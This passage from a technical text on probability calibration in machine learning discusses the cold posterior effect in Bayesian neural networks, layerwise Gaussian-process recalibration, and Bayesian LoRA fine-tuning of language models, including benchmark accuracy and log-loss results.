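Averaging over weights should predict better than a single setting if the model is right and the computation is accurate. Wenzel and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found the opposite. They used careful Monte Carlo sampling to average over the posterior, and the predictions were systematically worse than those of ordinary trained networks. For a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the predictions improved significantly when they replaced the posterior with

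p_T(w | data) ∝ [p(data | w) · p(w)]^(1/T)

and set T well below 1. T is the temperature of the posterior and is separate from the temperature that divides logits. A posterior with T below 1 is called cold, and it counts the evidence more than once. After a single head and with a uniform prior, T = 1/10 gives heads a probability of 11/12, or 0.92, instead of 2/3. As T approaches 0, the average approaches the prediction of the best-fitting weights, so the result suggests that networks do better with less averaging than Bayes' rule prescribes.

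Researchers have proposed several explanations. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) argue in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* that the usual priors assume too much label noise. The labels in MNIST and CIFAR are mostly right, so each is stronger evidence than the model assumes, and a cold posterior gives it more weight.

Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, found that cold posteriors were unnecessary for near-optimal performance and could be harmful. They attribute the cold posterior effect largely to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Other researchers have since found that the effect can persist even when the Bayesian model treats these copies properly. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) shows that misspecification causes the effect only when the ordinary posterior underfits,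 meaning it fits even the training data too loosely.

The approximation can also be the cause. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) combined several approximations with four families of priors and temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷, training on three image collections without data augmentation. The results depended strongly on the approximation and little on the family of priors. The cold posterior effect was pronounced for mean-field variational inference, which treats all weights as independent.

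This assumption can create a need for cooling. Suppose that a logit is the sum of 100 weights, and that the data constrain the sum to a variance of 1 but barely constrain the individual weights. The best mean-field approximation gives each weight a variance of about 1, so the sum has a variance of about 100. With T = 1/100, each weight gets a variance of 0.01, and the sum gets the correct variance of 1.

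The evidence against exact averaging is therefore weaker than it first appeared, but it still shows that practical approximations can have the wrong spread. Cheng and colleagues recommend tuning the temperature on held-out data before putting much effort into the prior. With this tuning, Bayesian neural networks need held-out labels, as recalibration does.

### Recalibration from several layers

Wenger and colleagues' Gaussian process recalibration used only the classifier's scores. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (Lee and Kim, 2025) also uses features from several layers of the network. Its method uses a Gaussian process to predict the difference between the outcome (1 if the network is right, 0 if it is wrong) and the network's confidence, then adds the predicted difference to the confidence. Two images with the same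 confidence can therefore receive different corrections, so this method could in principle reduce the grouping loss.

Lee and Kim tested their method on radar images of military vehicles taken from different angles than the training images. One network's accuracy was only 76%, and its ECE was 0.183. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.169, and the best version of their method reduced it to 0.085. When the method used features from only one layer, the ECE ranged from 0.088 to 0.144, depending on the layer and how they summarised its features.

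Temperature scaling was unlikely to help much here, because the network had been almost perfect on the validation images. Even so, Lee and Kim note that it did comparatively well on log loss and the Brier score, while their own method increased the log loss. On a second network, which was already well calibrated, their method lowered the ECE from 0.0105 to 0.0080 but slightly worsened the Brier score. These results are promising for data from a new source, but they don't establish a general advantage over temperature scaling.

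### Bayesian fine-tuning of language models

Large language models have too many weights for most of these methods. Developers often fine-tune such models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix and adds the product of two much smaller matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a LoRA of rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Bayesian versions of LoRA put a probability distribution over these numbers and average the model's predictions over samples from that distribution.

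*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods on Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and on Qwen3-VL models, which also process images. The table shows some of the results for models before and after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. The last column gives the log loss from assigning the same probability to every answer.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Log loss before | Log loss after | Equal probabilities |
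|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande (choosing the word that fits a sentence, two options) | 51.1% | 76.0% | 1.656 | 2.614 | 0.693 |
| SymbolicRegressionQA (matching a formula to a curve, four options) | 67.3% | 96.6% | 1.918 | 0.092 | 1.386 |

Both models were overconfident before fine-tuning, since their log loss was higher than if they had given every class equal probability. Instruction tuning may explain this. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) describes pre-trained language models as reasonably well calibrated, but the Qwen3-VL models had already been instruction-tuned, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning destroys calibration.

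On Winogrande, fine-tuning made the model much more accurate but worsened its log loss. If the wrong answers account for nearly all of the loss, the model typically gave the right answer a probability of about 0.00002 when it was wrong. The amount of data probably explains much of the contrast with SymbolicRegressionQA. Samplawski and colleagues used a small version of Winogrande, so the model saw the same sentences many times, while a program can generate almost unlimited examples for SymbolicRegressionQA. But more data doesn't help if the model fails to learn the task. On MathVerse, a set of mathematical problems with diagrams, accuracy barely changed, from 50.2% to 51.3%, and log loss rose from 1.749 to 4.757.

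Averaging over the LoRA weights can reduce this overconfidence, but so can temperature scaling. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, Samplawski and colleagues found that temperature scaling was competitive with two recent Bayesian methods across a range of Qwen3 sizes. On Winogrande, the performance of all the methods converged as the training set grew. The researchers argue that when fine-tuning hardly improves accuracy, as on several popular test sets, Bayesian fine-tuning is mostly a computationally intensive form of recalibration.

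The Bayesian methods may help more on unfamiliar questions. *Bayesian-LoRA*, which borrows its structure from Gaussian processes with inducing points, reports better log loss and strong calibration on shifted data, with models of up to 30 billion parameters. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026) estimates the prior before fine-tuning and finds that calibration improves if training uses it too. But averaging over LoRA weights leaves out uncertainty about the frozen weights, which contain most of what the model has learned.

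Developers outside the leading companies cannot apply these methods to models whose weights are secret. They have to rely on the model's stated confidence or on repeated answers, and can recalibrate either one on held-out questions. The amount of correction needed varies between models. In the test with generated portraits, GPT-5.6 Sol would have needed almost no correction on average, while Llama 4 Maverick would have needed a large one.
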